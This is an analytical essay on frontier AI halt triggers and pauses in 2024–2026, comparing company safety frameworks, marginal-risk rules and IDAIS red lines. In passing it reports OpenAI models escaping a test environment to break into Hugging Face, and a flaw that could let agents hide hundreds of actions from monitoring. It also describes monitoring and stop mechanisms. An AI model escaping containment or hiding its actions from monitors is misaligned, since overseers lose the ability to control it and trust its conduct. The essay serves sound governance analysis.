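| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after tests of the defences | Incident |
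| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Still held back in mid-November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | Safety standards |
| Anthropic, from November | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safeguards | Precaution |

### Who decides that a pause is over

In every row, one company stopped on its own and judged for itself whether it could resume. Outsiders had little way to check. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security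 overhaul* (2026).

California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest RL run. This could make the next decision to resume easier to check, although the assessors only evaluate and report, and OpenAI still decides.

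The means of stopping have improved faster than the rules about when to stop. OpenAI now has a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If its monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These pauses are halts of a kind, but each may last only an hour and affect a single experiment.

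None of the pauses was a coordinated halt. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities before developers have adequate safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

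## Why no halt followed in 2024 and 2025

For one of the episodes of 2024 and 2025 to have led to a halt, five things had to be true:

1. A trigger existed that covered the AI model involved.
2. The episode met the trigger's conditions.
3. Someone with authority found that it had.
4. The trigger required a halt, and not just safeguards.
5. Whoever had to stop did so.

The espionage campaign run through Claude is the best test case because it came closest to meeting the proposed triggers. Thresholds set by companies other than Anthropic did not cover Claude, so the table applies each of them as if the spies had used that company's own model.

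| Trigger | Where the argument first failed | What else stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line | Nobody had the authority to rule on it | No government had made it binding |
| Seoul commitments | They contained no cyber condition | Each company judged itself |
| Anthropic's policy | It contained no cyber threshold | Anthropic had promised only further assessment |
| OpenAI, High | OpenAI rated no model High in cybersecurity in 2025 | Only safeguards had to follow |
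| OpenAI, Critical | The campaign did not meet the conditions | The halt would have ended once OpenAI set a standard |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Nobody showed a tenfold cut in costs | A hold was optional |
| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | Nobody showed full automation or a well-protected target | Meta could revise the condition |

### A trigger that covered the model

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published a safety policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Korean company Naver. But each policy binds only the company that wrote it, so only Anthropic's applied to the attackers' use of Claude.

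Anthropic's policy had committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The levels depended on what a model could do in weapons development and automated AI research, so nothing a hacker did with Claude could have triggered the pause.

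Anthropic was arguably free to add a cyber threshold as soon as it learned of the extortion case, but it had left the matter to a future version of the policy. That version took effect on 24 February 2026, three months after the report on the espionage campaign. It included two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research, but still none for cyberattacks.

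The policy probably has no cyber condition for halting development because Anthropic limits it to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and a handful of data thefts falls far short of that. This choice is defensible, but it left the company that knew most about AI-run intrusions without such a condition.

### An episode that met the conditions

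The campaign probably met the wording of OpenAI's High threshold but did not meet the Critical threshold. It was also good, though disputable, evidence that Claude had crossed the IDAIS red line.

The best objection to the verdict on Critical is that the public record shows only what people tried to do. Defenders had little reason to write exploits, and spies do not publish theirs. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. But OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cyber risks, even without safeguards. Outsiders could not check this, but it is consistent with the poor record of a stronger Claude model at writing browser exploits in early 2026. It therefore seems unlikely that models in 2025 had a hidden ability to exploit many hardened critical systems. A hidden ability at the High level is much more plausible, but High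 did not require a halt.

### A finding by someone with authority

The IDAIS scientists wanted governments to enforce their red line, but no body had the job of deciding whether an AI system had crossed it. At their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, they proposed global authorities to coordinate on AI risk, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). They also wanted more research on verification, so that others could trust what developers and states claim about safety. No such global authority was in place when Anthropic detected the spies a year later.

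Even a well-staffed authority would have needed Anthropic's help to establish that Claude had crossed the line, because only Anthropic had the session records. Anthropic would also have been the company that had to stop.

The US Congress is the best counterexample. It heard sworn testimony from an Anthropic witness in December 2025 and had the power to demand more records. But no law prohibited companies from having a model that could carry out such attacks, so Congress had no violation to rule on. It could only have passed a new law, which would have applied to later models.

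In June 2026, The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* reported that the US government had decided to put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced model. These controls limit who can receive the model, but they don't stop the company from training the next one.

That October, there was still no body to judge whether a trigger had been met. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), scientists from 34 countries asked for an organisation that would oversee containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* that Canada's AI minister had discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 countries. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen,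 considered the existing AI Act sufficient to address the risk of rogue AI systems.

### How a rival's release can lower the bar

If OpenAI had rated a model High in cybersecurity in 2025, its framework would have required safeguards, not a halt. The Safety Advisory Group must also recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That principle is reasonable, but it makes a general halt the group's last resort.

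The safeguards OpenAI must apply also depend on what other companies do. Its framework has a section on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds when similar models already exist. This section lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays stricter than the rival and judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and share information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger.

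Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to misuse a High model for hacking, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 40. A criminal blocked by OpenAI's safeguards can switch to the rival's model, so most of OpenAI's extra strictness no longer prevents attacks. OpenAI could announce that it was lowering its own standard to 60. If the rival later dropped to 20, OpenAI could lower its standard again. It would always be stricter than the rival, but how low it could go would depend on the least careful company.

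Even without a formal adjustment, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other things, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's duty to announce a change applies only to formal adjustments, so an outsider might not learn how much a rival's release had influenced an ordinary decision.

Google uses similar reasoning in its September 2025 framework. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the risk added by its own release "likely low". Google may only need to match the security that others use to protect comparable models' files from theft, whereas OpenAI has to exceed the rival's level of protection when it lowers its own. Google may also accept weaker safeguards if few people have tried to misuse models at that level of capability.

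The idea behind these rules is sound, because a safeguard that only sends criminals to a competitor burdens honest users without protecting anyone. Google says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

But the reasoning assumes that the models are interchangeable, and they may not be. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the spies chose Claude because it was the most advanced technology available. A second supplier also makes attackers harder to stop, because a group that loses its accounts at one company can carry on at the other. And if every company counts only the risk it adds, the first to release a dangerous model bears nearly all the responsibility, however large the total risk becomes.

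These rules could also shorten a halt. OpenAI's marginal-risk section covers Critical models, and its halt clause applies only until the company has specified a standard for them. If a rival released a Critical model while OpenAI was still working on that standard, OpenAI could argue for a lower one and resume sooner. This suggests that a halt by one company would have been fragile. It does not explain what happened in 2025, when OpenAI rated no model High in cybersecurity and so had no required High cyber safeguards to lower.

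### Competition and the weakening of pledges

No company broke a duty to halt on cyber grounds in 2025, because none had one. The only evidence of what the companies would have done under such a duty is how they later treated their pledges, and two of them rewrote theirs in 2026.

Anthropic removed its pause pledge in the February 2026 version of its policy, which it describes as voluntary. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

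Anthropic gives a fuller argument in the policy, describing what it calls a collective action problem. Suppose three companies are developing similar models and the most careful one pauses for six months. The other two keep going, so society still faces the risk from their models. The careful company falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the strongest systems. The pause might therefore leave the world less safe.

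That could well happen, but the argument holds only if the pause has little influence on anyone else. A pause by a leading company might make customers and governments ask why the others had not stopped. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could also make the argument, and most of them probably think so. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected a situation that, it conceded, "has not yet arisen".

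In place of the pledge, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promised to follow the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such a promise can solve the problem if somebody can verify what everyone is doing, but without verification each company may wait for the others indefinitely. Anthropic seems to agree, since it wrote that the best solution was probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether those cases are good enough.

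In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, though no pledge required it to and no rival did the same. This later decision complicates both Anthropic's argument and the criticism of it, because a company can evidently stop alone for a while, and may still pause after dropping its promise to do so.

Meta's change looks more dramatic than it is. In the framework of February 2025, Meta (2025) gave its highest risk level the heading "Stop development". In its 2026 replacement, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the heading is "Develop with Mitigations". The conditions changed as well:

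| | February 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model Critical | It would uniquely enable an attack scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| When development may continue | Once Meta finds adequate mitigations, or moves the model to a lower level | Only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
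| Heading for the High level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Network in Cyber 1 | Fully patched, with best-practice protection | Security typical of that kind of organisation |
| The model's part in Cyber 1 | Complete automation | Substantial contribution |
| Damage in Cyber 1 | Such as ransom or theft of critical secrets | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |

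Meta's new framework still forbids further development in some cases, despite the milder heading. It also covers more models, because "substantially contribute" is a much easier condition to meet than "uniquely enable". The table of levels uses the vague phrase "acceptable levels", but the text below it is stricter and says Meta will continue only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

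The new wording removes the main obstacles to the espionage campaign meeting Cyber 1. Claude clearly made a substantial contribution, and the victims' security may have been typical. Whether the campaign qualified would then depend mostly on the size of the losses, which nobody has reported. Meta made its trigger easier to reach in one respect and harder in another, and made the response sound less drastic.

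The best evidence that companies would have complied in 2025 is that they later accepted real delays. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days in September 2026 and delayed its largest run that summer. But it chose most of those pauses itself, and when a model did reach Critical, it interpreted its halt clause narrowly. The White House accord that six leading companies signed that autumn has no formal enforcement mechanism either.

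### The defence rationale

Anthropic had another reason for continuing, which did not depend on competitors. In its November 2025 report on the espionage campaign, it defended the continued development of models that attackers can misuse in this way by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. The company's investigators had used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the campaign.

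One objection is that this reason would excuse any level of capability. A model that could break into every bank in the world would also be the best available tool for finding the banks' flaws. If that were enough to rule out a halt, no cyber threshold could justify one.

To avoid this, the defence rationale needs a condition under which it would fail. The most natural one compares how quickly attackers and defenders benefit. In the invented Ferry case, a third of the companies using the program had not installed the patch 45 days after its release. An AI system that finds the flaw earlier helps defenders, but if an attacker's system can compare the old and new code and build an exploit within a day of the patch, every company that takes longer than a day to update is worse off. Whether more capable models help defenders on balance therefore depends partly on how fast people install patches,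 which an AI company does not control.

In June 2026, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) likewise acknowledged that AI would improve defence "over time" but warned that it also increases the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. Defenders may be worse off until those improvements arrive. Better patching would also do little against deception. Experts and policymakers convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) expected AI to strengthen the discovery and repair of flaws while making impersonation and other attacks on human trust more effective.

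Defenders don't benefit automatically, as the companies themselves have recognised. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, signed an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks* (2026), the signatories urged technology companies to make AI-powered defences accessible to operators of critical infrastructure, and governments to spend more on cybersecurity.

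The rationale best supports giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It supports selling a model to everyone on the day it is ready much less strongly, because attackers then get it at the same time as defenders. In 2025, the rationale could have justified continuing to train Claude while restricting its hacking abilities to verified security professionals.

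### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model's files, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Attackers were already using such models in 2025. That July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen wrote commands for collecting information about the infected computer and copying documents. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group.

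The LameHug malware used Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, so a halt at Anthropic or OpenAI would have made no difference to it. Alibaba is not among the twelve developers on METR's list, and even a halt there would have come too late, because Qwen was already public. The malware reached Qwen through an online service run by Hugging Face, which could have blocked the malware's access, but the hackers could then have run a copy of the model themselves.

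This is a serious objection to relying on any one company's halt, but Qwen did far less in this case than Claude did in the espionage campaign. If the strongest closed models are ahead of the open ones, a halt at the leading companies can still delay the most capable attacks until open models catch up. The delay might be only months, but it could be worthwhile if defenders use it to patch their systems.

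Open models also create a lasting problem for the marginal-risk rules. A company that sells access to a High model with weak safeguards can strengthen them later, but if it publishes the model's files, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can take back the copies. Once one developer releases an open-weight High model, every other company can permanently cite it as a reason why its own release adds little risk.

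### What the London statement asks of states

The IDAIS scientists discussed the subject again in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. They expected groups and individuals with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and they thought some damage was now likely. The full statement appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

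The scientists asked states to recognise the threat as a common one, and assigned a particular responsibility for coordination to the United States and China. On cyberattacks, they had six requests:

- Governments should urgently harden critical infrastructure.
- The leading AI countries should develop their own capacity to test models for cyberattack abilities.
- Governments and developers should jointly set cyber thresholds that trigger testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delayed release.
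- Developers should give verified defenders early access to models with advanced cyber abilities and use measures such as identity checks to keep malicious users out.
- Governments and industry should share information about AI-enabled threats and vulnerabilities.
- Governments should pay for long-term improvements, such as replacing outdated systems.

The request for thresholds addresses several failures of 2025. The scientists wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", which would bind companies that had written no threshold of their own. If governments could run their own tests, the developer would no longer be the only one who could say whether its model had reached the threshold. Delays would matter most for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release.

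Crossing the red line would have milder consequences under the London proposal than under the Beijing statement of 2024, which ruled out even developing a system that does so. A company could train such a model and use it internally while it waited for permission to release it. The proposal would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in three months later, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment before release. In the October open letter, scientists responded to that kind of danger by asking developers to disconnect cyber-capable models from the internet at first.

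The London statement also omits the hardest part, which is how capable a model must be to reach the threshold. The IDAIS scientists did not define "serious" or "autonomously" in 2024, and a legal compact would have to settle these questions before anyone could enforce it.

### Too high, working as designed, or never meant to apply

The lack of a halt has three common explanations. The companies may have set their triggers too high. The triggers may have worked as designed, because the harm was small, or nobody may have seriously intended to apply them.

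The evidence from 2025 mostly supports the view that the companies' triggers worked as designed. The known intrusions caused nothing close to the severe harm that OpenAI wrote its framework to prevent. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reported that its participants broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and state hackers still relied mainly on phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws, because those methods kept working.

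However, that finding concerns what attackers had chosen to do, and capability thresholds are supposed to give warning before attackers catch up. Attackers who can get in with simple methods have no reason to show that they can use harder ones. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the attacks that used Claude Code, citing them as an example of how efforts to reduce the risk are lagging behind, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

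The pauses of 2026 help test the three explanations because each implies a different outcome. If the triggers were too high, serious trouble should have occurred below them. If they worked as designed, companies should have stopped when a model reached them. If nobody meant to apply them, companies should have ignored or rewritten them as models approached them.

The models that broke into Hugging Face were not rated above the Critical threshold, yet OpenAI stopped more of its work after that incident than when Astra reached Critical. The company evidently saw good reasons to stop that its halt trigger did not cover. The trigger may have measured the wrong thing, rather than being set too high. It was based on the models' capabilities, while the danger came from their actions and a poorly sealed test environment. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who did not sign the October letter, has argued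 that such incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. If he is right, a lower capability threshold would have stopped a lot of harmless work, and better containment would have been a more direct solution.

The Astra case is some evidence that the trigger worked. OpenAI tested the model, announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, paused the work that did not meet its new controls, and later confirmed the rating. A company that had never intended to apply its framework could have found reasons to rate Astra High instead, since the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" is very open to interpretation.

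The history of the halt clauses suggests the opposite. Google's first two frameworks mentioned putting development on hold, but in September 2025 the company said it required misuse safeguards only for external deployment. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge five months later, and Meta replaced "Stop development" with a milder heading. OpenAI kept its wording but continued some of the work on a model it could not show to be below the threshold. Each company had some reason for its decision, and Meta widened its trigger at the same time. Still, all four ended up with more freedom to continue than a plain reading of their earlier promises would have given them, and this seems unlikely to be a coincidence, since they were competing with one another.

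The accusation that nobody meant to apply the triggers is therefore too strong for the companies' thresholds as a whole, but fairly accurate for an automatic halt. The companies were willing to test their models, add safeguards and sometimes stop, but they were much less willing to let a rule written a year or two earlier determine when they had to stop.

None of the three explanations fits the IDAIS red line well. The scientists did not set it too high, since Claude had arguably crossed it by September 2025. It did not work as designed, because they had designed it for governments to enforce and no government had adopted it. The scientists probably meant it to apply, but they had no power to stop anyone.
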